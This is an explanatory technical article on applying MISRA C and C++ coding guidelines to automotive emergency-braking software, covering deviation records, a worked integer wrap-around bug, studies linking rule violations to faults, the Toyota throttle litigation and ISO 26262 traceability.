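A coding rule is decidable if a tool can, in principle, always determine whether a piece of code complies with it. Rules about the types of variables or the spelling of names are usually decidable. A rule is undecidable if compliance depends on what happens when the program runs.

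Rule 9.1, which forbids reading a local variable before the program has given it a value, is undecidable, meaning that no tool can always tell whether a program breaks it. If such a tool existed, an engineer could take any program that never reads an unset variable and add one line at the very end that does. The new program would break the rule if and only if the original program reached its end, so the tool's answer would show whether the original finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this for every such program.

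When a checker cannot determine whether code violates a guideline, it can stay silent and miss some violations, warn and raise some false alarms, or issue a separate "possible violation" message for an engineer to investigate. Bagnara and colleagues found that 40 of the 173 guidelines in force in 2018 depend on the program's run-time behaviour, so this uncertainty affects a substantial minority of them.

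No algorithm can determine for every program whether a variable is read before it is set, but a team can make its own program easy to check by giving every variable a value where it is declared. Bagnara and colleagues prefer this to a more sophisticated tool because another programmer must also confirm that the value is right, and they think this should take no more than 30 seconds to a minute per variable. In emergency-braking code, for example, an engineer who sets the distance to the nearest obstacle to 0 just to satisfy Rule 9.1 gives the braking logic a value that means a collision is happening now.

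### From enforcement plan to compliance summary

A claim of MISRA compliance applies to a project, never to a company. *MISRA Compliance:2020* (MISRA, 2020) sets out the procedure for making the claim, which recent editions of the guidelines make compulsory. The procedure assumes an acquirer and a supplier, here the carmaker and the company that writes its AEB software.

The supplier first writes an enforcement plan, which lists every guideline and whether the team will check it by compiler, analysis tool or manual review. For each tool, the plan must include the version, the settings and evidence that the tool detects violations. The settings are easy to overlook. IAR's *MISRAC2012-Rule-12.4*, for instance, shows that the company's checker leaves its test for that rule off by default, so the carmaker could not tell from the tool's name alone whether anyone had run that test.

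The two companies then agree on a re-categorisation plan. They may make guidelines stricter, turning advisory into required or required into mandatory. They may loosen only advisory guidelines, which they can "disapply", meaning that nobody checks them, if they write down why. According to MISRA, engineers have a compelling reason to break only a few of the required guidelines, so a carmaker can make most of them mandatory from the start.

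Some departures recur on every project, and companies can prepare for these with deviation permits. A permit describes a situation in which breaking a guideline is acceptable and the conditions that apply. MISRA publishes its own permits, particularly for code that accesses hardware. A permit does not authorise a departure by itself, because the team must still show that its code fits the description.

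That is the job of the deviation record. The supplier must give at least one of four reasons: better code quality overall, access to hardware, a conflict that arises when outside code joins the system, or outside code that nobody wrote to MISRA's guidelines. A developer's convenience is not a reason, and neither is a violation that a reasonable rewrite would avoid. A record for the radar driver in the example stack could look like this:

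| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | AEB-DEV-014, approved |
| Guideline | Rule 11.4, against converting between integers and pointers (advisory in MISRA C, required on this project) |
| Use case | The driver turns a fixed address into a pointer to read the radar's status register |
| Reason | Access to hardware |
| Background | The register exists only at that address; a wrong or misaligned address can cause undefined behaviour |
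| Alternative considered | The compiler supplier's register definitions, which do not include this radar chip |
| Locations | Three, tagged AEB-DEV-014_1 to AEB-DEV-014_3 |
| Risk | With a wrong address, the driver could take a silent radar for a working one |
| Conditions | A second engineer compares the address with the data sheet; at start-up the driver reads the chip's identity code and disables AEB if it is wrong |
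| Approval | Raised by the driver's author, approved by the software safety lead; both sign and date |

Bagnara and colleagues use the same rule to explain the purpose of deviations. A guideline identifies a dangerous practice, and an engineer may use it only if it is necessary and safe and a colleague can quickly see from the deviation record that both are true.

A sceptical reader can learn a lot from a record of a departure, as MISRA's own sample shows. In the sample, engine software multiplies two 16-bit numbers. Following Rule 10.6, the multiplication takes up to 100 processor cycles because the compiler calls a slow library routine, whereas code that breaks the rule gives the same result in one cycle. The sample considers a faster clock, a new processor, another compiler and a rewritten library, and gives reasons why each would fail. But at the stated clock speed of 25 MHz, 100 cycles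 take 4 microseconds, which is within the 10-microsecond limit that the software supposedly misses. The rest of the calculation may well use up the remaining 6 microseconds, but the record doesn't show this, so a reviewer should ask about it. The record is also numbered D_00102, while the comment in its code refers to R_00102, so an engineer who searched the code for the record's number would not find the right place.

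At the end of the project, the supplier writes a compliance summary and marks each guideline in it as "compliant", "deviations", "violations" or "disapplied". A mandatory guideline can only be "compliant", and a required one can be "compliant" or "deviations". The entry for each guideline is its worst result in any component of the project. If the team checked an advisory guideline throughout its own code but not in one library it had bought, the entry is "disapplied".

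### One line of braking code

Suppose the example car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind a car doing 25. The gap is growing, so there is no danger. The braking decision calculates the closing speed with this line, in which all three variables are unsigned 16-bit integers, able to hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535:

```c
closing_speed = own_speed - lead_speed;
```

The correct answer is −5, which the variable cannot hold. C stores −5 + 65,536 = 65,531 instead. At 65,531 metres per second, the car would cover the 40 metres in 0.6 milliseconds, so the software requests full braking. The radar check does not prevent this, because there is a car ahead. This is the false intervention that the team rated ASIL C.

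MISRA C does not catch this wrap-around. The ban on undefined behaviour does not apply, because the C standard defines the result. SEI, the software institute behind the CERT C coding standard, quotes it as saying that unsigned arithmetic "can never produce an overflow"; the value starts again from zero. Rule 12.4 covers wrap-around only in constant expressions, whose value the compiler can work out in advance, and speeds from a sensor are not constants. In a comparison with CERT C, MISRA (2025) confirms that its 2023 edition does not address wrap-around anywhere else. According to MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 12.4*, this is because programmers sometimes want a running program to wrap, for instance in a counter.

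The line also complies with Rule 10.3, which forbids storing a value in a narrower type, although this rule looks more relevant. On a processor with 32-bit integers, C performs the subtraction in 32 bits and gets −5, which becomes wrong only when it is stored in 16 bits. But MISRA C has its own system of types, in which combining two 16-bit unsigned numbers gives another 16-bit unsigned number. MISRA's sample deviation relies on this system when it treats the product of two 16-bit numbers as a 16-bit value. By the same reasoning, the result of the subtraction is already a 16-bit value, so storing it in 16 bits doesn't break the rule.

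That leaves Directive 4.1, which is required. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Dir 4.1* explains that it includes arithmetic errors. A careful team would satisfy it by working out the possible range of every calculation. If both speeds lie between 0 and 70, their difference lies between −70 and 70, so an unsigned variable is wrong. But a team can also satisfy the directive just by writing a sentence. The open-source Xen project, whose software runs several operating systems on one computer, documents its measures under the directive category by category. Under "unexpected wrapping" it states that only unsigned integers wrap and that all these cases are expected. That may be true of Xen, but its checker only checks that such a statement exists, so the same sentence in the AEB project's files would also produce a clean report.

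One guideline covers the faulty line, and whether the team catches the fault depends on how seriously it takes that guideline. The team can easily fix the line by converting both speeds to signed 32-bit integers before subtracting and storing the result in a third.

Even a careful team's range check would miss a subtraction written in the wrong order. If the engineer repairs the types but writes `lead_speed - own_speed`, every value fits its variable and the code satisfies every guideline. Yet the software will report danger when the vehicle ahead pulls away and none when the gap closes. Only a test or a comparison of the code with the requirement will reveal the error.

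### Which language for which layer

In C++, the faulty line would probably draw a warning, though for a different reason. The current guidelines, MISRA C++:2023, merge the older MISRA and AUTOSAR sets and contain 175 rules and four directives for C++17 (Werner and Wübbeke, 2026). Their rule on wrap-around again covers only constants. But Rule 7.0.5 forbids automatic conversions from unsigned to signed numbers, and C++ makes such a conversion before it subtracts unsigned 16-bit numbers on a 32-bit machine. In the MISRA forum thread *Rule 7.0.4*, the user cgpzs (2024) asked whether shifting a 16-bit number breaks Rule 7.0.5 in this way. The MISRA C++ group agreed that it does, although the shift was one of its own "compliant" examples. The warning would at least make an engineer look at the subtraction. If the engineer silences it by converting both speeds to unsigned 32-bit numbers, the result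 is 4,294,967,291, which is still wrong.

In Rust, the test version of the program normally halts when this subtraction goes below zero, but the release version wraps to 65,531, as in C, unless the team switches the check on. Halting is safer than false braking only if another program detects it and disables AEB in an orderly way. The programmer can also use a form of subtraction that returns "no valid result", which the code must then handle. In SPARK, a subset of the Ada language, the engineer can declare closing speed as a number from 0 to 70. The proof tool then requires a proof that the result always stays in that range, and no such proof exists for this line. But Ada also has integer types that wrap on purpose, and the team would lose this protection by using one.

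The stronger argument for Rust is memory safety. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects programs that use memory after releasing it, and the running program stops if it tries to read past the end of an array. Rust Blog's *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (2026) reports interviews with engineers in the field, one of whom estimated that the compiler does "roughly 90%" of what the team used to check with external tools. That is one person's impression, but moving checks into the compiler is sound in principle, because the compiler runs the same checks every time and nobody can forget to start them.

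MISRA rejects the conclusion that C is unsuitable. Andrew Banks, who chairs the MISRA C working group, told Flaherty in *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* that many vulnerabilities come from developers who take shortcuts, although the engineer who subtracted the two speeds took none. MISRA (2025) also maps MISRA C:2025 to a public catalogue of software weaknesses and finds a relevant guideline for all 42 entries on memory safety. The mapping is useful but proves less than the count suggests. MISRA itself rates the coverage of five entries as weak, including integer overflow. Most of the entries on reading or writing outside an array depend on Rule 18.1, and checking that rule reliably requires predicting run-time values.

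C still has practical advantages. Compilers exist for almost every processor, programs can reach the hardware directly, and many engineers know the language and many tools support it. Rust's guidelines are less settled. According to *Writing Rust Code incl. Coding Guidelines*, from the open-source automotive project Eclipse S-CORE, the most comprehensive set is JA1020, which dates from March 2026 and has an update planned for late that year. Another set, the Safety-Critical Rust Coding Guidelines, still lacks many of its intended rules. MISRA has added a document on which of its C guidelines make sense for Rust. The Rust Blog interviews suggest that teams worry most about assembling evidence for all the libraries they use and keeping those libraries stable for the life of a product.

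MISRA has no edition for GPU code. Engineers often write this code in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, and can apply MISRA C++ to the parts that are ordinary C++. The rules don't specifically cover thousands of GPU threads working on the same image, so the team needs its own rules, for example on which threads may write to which memory. If the checker cannot read the CUDA extensions, MISRA expects the team to find another way to check them. The supplier of a closed GPU library may provide a statement of compliance, but the buyer cannot fully verify it.

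For the example stack, a reasonable allocation would be:

| Layer | Choice | Main reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drivers, brake command | MISRA C:2025 | Direct hardware access, wide choice of compilers | Safety depends on checkers, reviews and deviations |
| Operating system | The supplier's language, usually C | Rewriting it is unrealistic | The team must review violations it cannot fix |
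| Middleware | MISRA C++:2023 | Most existing middleware and libraries use C++ | A large language that changes quickly |
| Object detector | MISRA C++:2023, with project rules for GPU code | GPU tools build on C++ | No established rules for the GPU part |
| Braking decision | SPARK, or Rust with overflow checks on | Small, new and rated ASIL C | Fewer trained engineers, and a boundary with C code |

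The boundary in the last row needs attention because neither SPARK nor Rust can check what the C code on the other side does with shared memory.

### Bringing old code into line

A new language or standard is easiest to adopt for new code. exida describes an automotive project that applied a MISRA checker to existing C and got thousands of messages on the first run. Half of them came from just seven rules, such as a ban on one style of comment, and engineers fixed these quickly, partly with scripts over a weekend. The rules on conversions between number types were much harder to satisfy. Engineers tried combinations of conversions until the checker reported no more messages and the code still seemed to work, but in some cases the calculations then gave wrong results.

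MISRA warns that a project that checks for compliance only late will spend much time re-coding and re-testing, and can easily introduce new defects. If engineers make 3,000 changes and get one in 500 wrong, they add six faults to code that may have worked for years. For code with a good record, MISRA advises weighing the benefit of compliance against the risk of new faults, and leaving the code alone can be the right decision.

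A team can also set priorities among the guidelines. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) sorts them by the problem each one addresses, and puts 41 of the 175 guidelines of that time into a group on misuse of the language, the compiler tools and the standard library. Code that breaks one of these may have no defined meaning, so an engineer with limited time should start with this group and leave the guidelines on comments for later.

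### Signs of misuse

A compliance summary can look the same whether a team took the procedure seriously or worked around it, so an assessor has to examine the underlying records and code.

Blanket deviations are a warning sign. A record that covers "all drivers" and gives "legacy code" as the reason excuses violations that nobody has looked at, including future ones. A wide scope can be acceptable. MISRA's sample record applies to a whole project, but it permits only one kind of multiplication and lists ten tagged locations. Repeated risk entries are another warning sign, because if the same statement that there is no risk appears in fifty records, someone has probably copied it.

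Suppressing warnings makes violations harder to see. Most checkers let a programmer switch off a warning with a comment in the code. This is legitimate when the comment refers to an approved deviation or to a recorded investigation of a false alarm. exida's guidance recommends working towards zero violations, but not by adding comments that merely suppress the warnings. Some tools can also hide every violation in older code automatically, a feature that Parasoft advertises. This helps engineers see new mistakes, but the old violations still need review.

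An assessor can test for this in an afternoon by searching the braking code for suppression comments and comparing the list with the register of deviations and investigations. If the search finds 60 comments and the register accounts for 45, someone has silenced the checker in 15 places without approval.

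## What compliance with a coding standard says about faults and accidents

A clean MISRA C report shows that code avoids certain constructions. It would be much stronger evidence if such code also contained fewer faults. Researchers can measure whether it does, but few have tried, and the most detailed attempts concern television software.

### Matching violations to bug fixes

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, studied the driver for a small card, made by the chipmaker NXP, that let a phone or handheld computer receive television. The driver had about 91,000 lines of C, and they analysed 214 versions from August 2006 to June 2007.

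The test was possible because NXP's developers followed no coding standard on this project, though they tried to keep compiler warnings low. Developers working to MISRA C would have removed most violations as soon as a checker reported them, leaving few to compare with the faults.

The researchers checked every version against the 2004 edition of MISRA C and followed each violation from version to version until someone changed or deleted the line. NXP's records linked each change to the problem report it was meant to solve, if there was one. A violation counted as a hit if the change fixed a fault, and as a miss if the change had another purpose or the violation was still there at the end of the project. A rule's hit rate is its hits divided by all its violations.

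Fault fixes touched 17 per cent of the more than 300,000 different lines in the driver's history, so marking lines at random would give a hit rate of about 17 per cent by chance. The developers had broken 72 of the 141 rules at least once. Boogerd and Moonen found hit rates significantly above 17 per cent for nine of those 72 rules and a hit rate of zero for 29. When they sorted the rules into three groups by whether violations rose and fell with the number of open faults, no group had an average hit rate above 7 per cent. A line that broke a rule was therefore less likely than an average line to need a fix.

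The best and worst scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because many of them rest on few violations. Four of the nine successful rules had only two violations each, one of which was a hit. Two lines picked at random have a 31 per cent chance of including at least one hit (1 − 0.83²). Of the 29 rules with no hits, 24 had 16 violations or fewer, and 16 random lines would contain no hits about one time in 20.

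The results are more reliable for rules with hundreds of violations. The rule requiring braces around every loop body had 277 violations, about 1 per cent of which were hits. The rule that a function should have only one exit had 402 violations and a hit rate of 2 per cent. Enforcing these two rules would have required hundreds of edits, few of them connected to the driver's known faults.

These hit rates are probably too low, because the method misses some real connections between violations and faults. If a programmer forgot to check an input and the fix adds the check on a new line, no old line changes, so the method counts the violation next to the new line as a miss.

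### A different project and a different list of rules

Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated the test on a larger and more mature NXP product, a component of television software. They analysed about 40 releases, again from a team that followed no coding standard. The checker found violations of 88 rules, on 30 per cent of all lines.

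One rule accounted for 83 per cent of the reported violations. If each violation is counted only once over the whole project, the reported figures give about 183,000 out of 269,000, or 68 per cent. The rule bans comments that begin with two slashes, which have no effect when the program runs.

Developers changed only 17 per cent of the files during the project, so the researchers also calculated hit rates for those files alone. In these files, ten rules predicted the location of faults significantly better than chance, with hit rates from 10 to 40 per cent. Three of the ten concern conversions between number types. An architect on the project also thought these conversions were related to known faults, and the team was already correcting them.

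The two projects came from the same company and used the same language, yet their lists of useful rules barely overlap:

| Rule | Card driver | Television component (changed files) |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic conversions between certain integer types | 11%, below chance | 15%, significantly above chance |
| No bit-by-bit operations on signed numbers | 24%, significantly above chance | 6%, not significant |
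| Every function declared before use | 27%, significantly above chance | 14%, significantly above chance |

Boogerd and Moonen say the last of these is the only rule on both lists, but by their published figures a second rule, which advises against mixing the increment operator `++` with other operators, is also on both. A carmaker still cannot take a list of rules that predicted faults in a television project and apply it to emergency braking. Boogerd and Moonen recommend starting with a small set of rules suited to the field and adding those that turn out to predict faults in the project itself.

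Other evidence is also discouraging. Boogerd and Moonen cite a 2006 comparison of 18 projects by Wojciech Basalaj, who reported that 12 of nearly 900 types of warning were more common in projects with more known faults. If he tested each type at the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce more than 20 such results. In *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, an email discussion among safety engineers, Gleirscher (2018) described an earlier study in which he and colleagues ran several analysis tools on medium-sized systems. Far fewer than 1 per cent of the findings were critical, and the tools' severity ratings often differed from reviewers' conclusions after reading the code. He did not match the tools' rules to MISRA's, and neither his systems nor NXP's were really safety-critical. Both NXP studies also used an edition of MISRA C that is now more than 20 years old.

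### When fixing violations adds faults

A rule that rarely finds faults may seem harmless, but every edit to working code can introduce a new fault. Suppose a team fixes N violations, a fraction t of them mark real faults, and each edit adds a fault with probability q. The team removes tN faults and adds qN, so the total changes by

N(q − t)

The clean-up pays off only if t is greater than q. With illustrative numbers:

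| Violations fixed | Marking a real fault (t) | Edits that add a fault (q) | Change in faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 5% | +30 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | −50 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.5% | −15 |

The usual estimate of q comes from Edward Adams, who studied the maintenance of IBM software in 1984 and put it at about 15 per cent. At that value, 61 of the 72 rules in the card-driver study would do more harm than good. But Adams studied corrections of real faults, which are probably much harder to get right than changes made to satisfy a coding rule, such as adding a pair of braces.

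Both t and q differ from rule to rule, so a single calculation for the whole standard can give the wrong answer. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 violations concern comments and braces and never mark a fault, and the script that fixes them gets one edit in 1,000 wrong. Fixing them adds 0.8 faults on average. The other 200 concern number conversions, where t is 15 per cent and q is 5 per cent, so fixing them removes a net 20 faults on average. A team with limited time should fix the 200 and test each edit carefully, because engineers in the project exida described got some calculations wrong while silencing such warnings.

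In *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, Hatton (2005) applied the argument to MISRA C as a whole. He ran checkers on seven commercial packages totalling about 135,000 lines, including software for engine management and a racing car. He took a figure of about eight detectable faults per 1,000 lines of C from earlier work. He estimated that even if the 2004 edition caught all eight, it would raise about 35 false alarms for each one. That makes t about 2.8 per cent. For every 1,000 lines, a team would make 288 edits, which would remove eight faults and, using Adams's figure, add 43. Hatton concluded that both editions then available were "far too noisy to be of any real use" unless teams refined or excluded the noisiest rules.

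Hatton's ratio is a rough estimate, because he did not check whether each warning marked a fault. He had also proposed a smaller set of rules himself. A rule that produces many warnings can still be useful. The rule on automatic integer conversions was the noisiest of the 2004 edition in Hatton's ranking, but it was one of the ten that predicted faults in NXP's television component.

More basically, the formula applies only to edits of finished code. An engineer who puts braces around a loop when first writing it makes no additional edit, so there is no extra chance of breaking working code. The calculation is therefore a good argument against a mass clean-up shortly before an audit, but a weak one against following the rules from the start of a project.

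### What fault counts leave out

The main reply to these studies is that coding standards have purposes besides preventing known faults. Some rules make code portable, so that it still works after the team changes its compiler or processor. A study of a project that lasts less than a year on one platform would probably miss this benefit. Other rules make code easier to read and maintain, as Gleirscher also acknowledges.

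Some rules make it possible to analyse the program, such as the ban on functions that call themselves. Each call uses some of the call stack, a fixed-size area of memory. If no function calls itself, directly or through others, a tool can follow every chain of calls and work out the most stack memory the program can need. If functions do call themselves, the tool also needs to know how many times. In NXP's television component, developers broke this rule 18 times and none of the violations was a hit. The team rated the braking decision in the example software stack ASIL C, and for that code it is still very useful to show that the call stack can never overflow into other data.

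This reply is stronger for some rules than for others. A team can explain exactly which analysis the ban on recursion makes possible, but it would struggle to do the same for a ban on `//` comments, which modern C compilers accept. It is also plausible that compliance saves reviewers time and prevents faults when a team moves to a new compiler, but the studies did not measure either benefit.

### Counting violations in Toyota's throttle software

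The best-known dispute about coding rules and accidents concerns Toyota. After reports of unintended acceleration, NHTSA asked NASA to investigate, and NASA engineers examined the 2005 Camry's engine software in 2010 and 2011. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, about a 2007 crash in which a 2005 Camry failed to stop. The driver was injured and her passenger died. The software experts Michael Barr and Philip Koopman testified for the plaintiffs.

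For NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, engineers checked the code against the 35 MISRA rules that a NASA tool could handle and found 7,134 violations of 14 rules. Nearly 99 per cent of these, 7,037, fell into three categories: macros used in place of functions, uses of the `#undef` directive, and doubtful macro formats. A macro is text that the compiler replaces with other text before translating the program, and careless use can produce surprising results. Because almost all the violations involved macros, the count provides little information about the rest of the code.

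In the same investigation, Coverity, a commercial analysis tool that its makers tuned to report only the most relevant problems, gave 1.41 warnings per 1,000 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, or 0.74 per 1,000 raw lines. NASA regards a rate near or below one as a general sign of a well-managed development process. The engineers also found a real defect, in which the code wrote 17 bytes to a 16-byte array, and confirmed that the extra byte did no harm. They traced none of the tools' warnings to unintended acceleration.

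Barr's team had about 18 months with the source code and checked it against the full 2004 edition. They found 81,514 violations, which Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, give as more than 80,000. The count is eleven times NASA's, mainly because Barr's team checked many more rules.

The Camry software had about 296,000 lines, excluding comments, so 81,514 violations come to about 275 per 1,000 lines. Hatton's estimates imply nearly 290 per 1,000 for the commercial software he measured. The comparison is rough because the tools and the ways of counting lines differ, but it suggests that Toyota's engineers broke MISRA C about as often as other C programmers of the time. One might reasonably expect fewer violations in software that controls a throttle.

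### Violations as a sign of how a company works

Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, treats the violations as one sign among many of a poor development process. He had not seen the source code and relied on documents, NASA's findings and what others had found in the code. Toyota had told NASA that its engineers followed an estimated half of the MISRA rules, but only 11 MISRA rules appeared in Toyota's own coding standard. Engineers also broke that standard, which required every `switch` statement, used to choose between several cases, to include a default for unexpected values. At least 105 of 343 `switch` statements had none. Koopman adds that Toyota reviewed only some modules, did so informally, and had no system for tracking bugs.

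Barr found violations of at least 32 per cent of Toyota's own rules and called this a lack of engineering discipline. This is a better argument than the raw count of MISRA C violations, because departing from a standard the company never adopted is not in itself careless. Failing to enforce rules it wrote itself suggests a weakness in its process. NASA was more cautious, saying that breaking Toyota's rules "does not automatically imply risk", though it can make code less clear and harder to maintain.

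One step in the plaintiffs' case, predicting bugs from the number of violations, goes too far. Both experts cited a 2004 presentation from Toyota that gave a ratio of one expected major bug for every 30 violations. Koopman notes that the figure came from infotainment software. Applied to the Camry, it would imply about 2,700 major bugs, which is hard to believe of a program that ran in hundreds of thousands of cars. NXP's results also show that such ratios can differ even between two projects at one company.

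The software engineer David Cummings, the best-known critic of the plaintiffs' case, argues in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* (2017) that critics could use the experts' arguments to disparage anyone's code, whatever its quality. He includes the count of MISRA violations among those arguments. His most detailed example concerns global variables, which any part of a program can change. Koopman had told the jury that the right number was academically zero, and that Toyota had about 10,000 in a million lines. Cummings downloaded the code of one of Koopman's university projects and counted at least 68 in 8,552 lines, which scales to 7,951 in a million.

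This is a fair answer to anyone who treats zero global variables as a universal standard, but it doesn't show that 10,000 were acceptable in Toyota's program, because a fault in a university research tool does not open a car's throttle. Koopman published a reply. Jones (2017), in the email discussion that Gleirscher joined, thought the reply had exposed many flaws in Cummings's argument, though he admitted that he did not know the background. He also pointed out that most research on source code measures executable statements rather than how programmers declare variables, so there is little evidence either way.

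### What the experts showed about the crash

To win, the plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that Toyota's software had more likely than not caused the crash, so evidence of bad code alone was not enough. The Camry's main processor ran 24 programs, or tasks. One of them, which the court documents call Task X, read the accelerator pedal, calculated how far to open the throttle and ran most of the fail-safes. The operating system used a single bit of memory to record whether each task was active. Barr argued that a software bug or a hardware fault could flip Task X's bit and stop the task, leaving the throttle at its last setting. The watchdog could not detect this.

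Tests in real cars supported part of the theory. When engineers deliberately stopped Task X, the driver lost control of the throttle. A second processor could still step in, but only when the driver pressed or released the brake. A driver already braking had to lift their foot completely, which few people would do in a car that won't slow down. Barr conceded in his slides that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He explained that restarting the car erased any trace of it because Toyota's software did not record such errors. He thought it more likely that Task X had stopped than that anything else had caused the accident, because witnesses described an alert driver who was braking and inspectors had found no mechanical fault or trapped pedal.

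Cummings considers this theory technically flawed and the verdict wrong. He set out his full reasoning in an IEEE article in December 2016. A driver, he argues, normally takes their foot off the accelerator before pressing the brake. Task X seems to have run every 8 milliseconds, so it would have returned the throttle to idle long before the foot reached the brake. If Task X stopped after that, the throttle would have stayed at idle and the brakes would have worked. If it stopped earlier, pressing the brake should have triggered the second processor's fail-safe.

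The theory therefore holds only if the fail-safe did not work or a further memory error wrote a large value into the throttle setting. Barr told the jury that one memory error can cause others, but he did not name a bug that would have damaged both places in memory. Cummings also objects that the car was accelerating under cruise control in one test and the driver was pressing both pedals in another, whereas the plaintiffs assumed that neither had happened in the crash. Nobody in this dispute is neutral, because Barr and Koopman testified for the plaintiffs and several carmakers have hired Cummings's company since he reviewed the trial.

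The evidence for the various claims differs greatly in strength:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The code broke many MISRA rules and some of Toyota's own | Counts by NASA and Barr |
| Task X could stop without the watchdog detecting it | Analysis of the code and tests in cars |
| The throttle could then stay open | Tests in which engineers stopped the task on purpose |
| Task X stopped by itself in the 2007 crash | Inference from witnesses, skid marks and the lack of another explanation |
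| A violation of a coding rule made it stop | None |

The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jurors could consider punitive damages. Koopman points out that NASA neither found a software cause nor ruled one out. He also notes that the $1.2 billion penalty Toyota paid in 2014 concerned floor mats and sticking pedals, not software.

Two MISRA rules did concern weaknesses that mattered to the plaintiffs' case. One bans functions that call themselves. Barr calculated that Toyota's program could fill 94 per cent of its stack before counting such calls, while Toyota had told NASA the figure was 41 per cent. The other requires programmers to check the error codes that functions return. Toyota's watchdog software discarded most error codes from the operating system, including those that Koopman said could have revealed a dead task.

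In NXP's television component, developers broke the rule on error codes about 14,000 times. Even in the files they changed, only 4 per cent of the violations were hits. A team that chose its rules by hit rate alone would probably have dropped this rule, but a single violation can be serious if it is in code meant to detect failures.

### What an assessor may infer

A clean report on the example stack means that a particular tool, with particular settings, found no unexcused violations of the rules it checked, not that the code has few faults. In the television component, Boogerd and Moonen found that the absence of violations in a file had no predictive value, and they advise treating such a file as uninspected. The example car's faulty closing-speed subtraction can also pass a MISRA check.

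An assessor should find out how the report became clean. If the history shows 2,000 edits to the braking code in the month before the audit, the team needs to show that it retested the code afterwards. Customers can cause such edits by refusing to accept deviations, since the supplier may then have to rewrite code that was safe. Banks (2018), of the MISRA C working group, remarked in the same email discussion that some industries and countries have a "cultural issue" with deviations.

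Before judging a report that lists violations, an assessor should sort them by rule and then by layer. Seven thousand macro violations may matter less than one unchecked error code in the brake command. The assessor can then compare the report with what the team promised. Fifty unrecorded violations are a bad sign from a supplier that claims full compliance, because its process should have caught them. Fifty thousand may be unsurprising in a library that wasn't written to MISRA C, though the team still has to show by other means that the library is safe to use. In the same exchange, Bennett (2018) treats a code complexity number above the limit as a reason to ask questions, and this approach works equally well for violations. After an accident, the violations can help investigators decide where to look, but they still have to show how a particular fault led to the crash.

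Trends in violation counts are easy to misread. Towards the end of the card-driver project, open faults went down while violations went up, largely because the developers had added an 8,000-line header file. For 15 rules in the television component, violations also tended to rise as faults fell. Boogerd and Moonen suggest that this could happen if developers explain each bug fix in a comment that begins with two slashes, because each comment adds a violation. A falling count is just as ambiguous, because a team can lower it by repairing code, suppressing warnings or changing the checker's settings.

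A trend in violations is more informative if the team tracks each rule separately, per 1,000 lines and with the same tool and settings, and compares the results with fault reports. An AEB team that links every fix to a fault report can also calculate each rule's hit rate, which is the share of its violations on lines that engineers later had to fix. If 30 of 200 conversion violations are on such lines, the hit rate is 15 per cent. When fixes touch only 5 per cent of all lines, that rate is evidence from the team's own braking code for enforcing the rule strictly.

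## Documentation: tracing each requirement to code, tests and the safety case

ISO 26262 calls for many more recorded links than those between bug fixes and fault reports. With full traceability, an engineer can follow links from a safety requirement to the design, the code, the tests and their results, or trace a line of code back to the reason it exists. People who did not write the software depend on these records, including the assessor and any engineer who later takes over the braking code.

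### The documents behind a release

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists the work products that engineers must create in each phase of software development. Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook from a company that sells development tools, reproduces the standard's overview. It has 17 entries, plus eight for software that engineers can configure for different cars. The index in Eclipse S-CORE's *ISO 26262* has the same 25. Several entries are later versions of the same document, so a shorter list covers them, roughly in the order in which engineers make them:

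| Work product | Question it answers for an outsider |
|---|---|
| Documentation of the development environment | Which languages, coding guidelines and tools did the team use? |
| Software safety requirements | What must the software do, and at which ASIL? |
| Hardware-software interface | What does the software expect from the processor and sensors? |
| Architectural design | Which part does which job, and what data do the parts exchange? |
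| Safety analysis and dependent failures analysis | How could each part cause harm, and what could make two supposedly independent parts fail together? |
| Unit design | How should each function work? |
| Unit implementation | What code did the engineers write? |
| Verification specification | Which checks did the team plan, and what counts as a pass? |
| Embedded software | What exactly goes into the car? |
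| Verification report | What happened when the team ran the checks? |
| Configuration and calibration data | Which settings does this model of car use? |

The team starts the verification report when it reviews the requirements and extends it in four later phases. Calibration data is easy to overlook. If the software brakes when the time to collision falls below a threshold, engineers can often change that threshold without changing the code, so the standard calls for evidence that the calibration data also meets the requirements.

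Real projects keep more records than this. Eclipse S-CORE's *Work products* lists 74 kinds, including security analyses, release plans and audit reports. S-CORE also expects every document to have an author, an approver, a revision number, a change history and a status. The revision number is especially important because a test report for release 4.1 proves little about release 4.2 until someone has checked what changed. S-CORE leaves the hazard analysis to the company that builds its software into a car. Its records can therefore trace the middleware only to requirements the project assumed, and the carmaker has to supply the rest of the chain.

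### One braking requirement from safety goal to test result

Suppose one requirement is that the example stack must command full braking within 100 ms after a confirmed obstacle's time to collision falls below 0.9 s, unless the driver overrides.

Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. The system confirms an obstacle when the camera's detector and the radar check agree on it. The driver can override the system, for example by pressing the accelerator hard.

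Ansys describes two levels between a safety goal and a software requirement. Functional safety requirements state what the system must do, and technical safety requirements assign the work to particular computers and sensors. A trace could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Safety goals | SG-1: no full braking without an obstacle (ASIL C). SG-2: brake when a collision is imminent (ASIL B) |
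| Functional safety requirement | FSR-05: brake fully if two sensors agree that a collision is imminent |
| Technical safety requirement | TSR-12: the AEB computer compares camera and radar and sends the request to the brake controller |
| Software safety requirement | SSR-031: the requirement above (ASIL C) |
| Design element | Braking decision, which runs every 20 ms |
| Function | `decide_full_braking`, revision 57 |
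| Tests | UT-031-1 to -4: the logic. UT-031-5 and -6: times to collision of 899 and 900 ms. IT-031: delay on the car's own processor |
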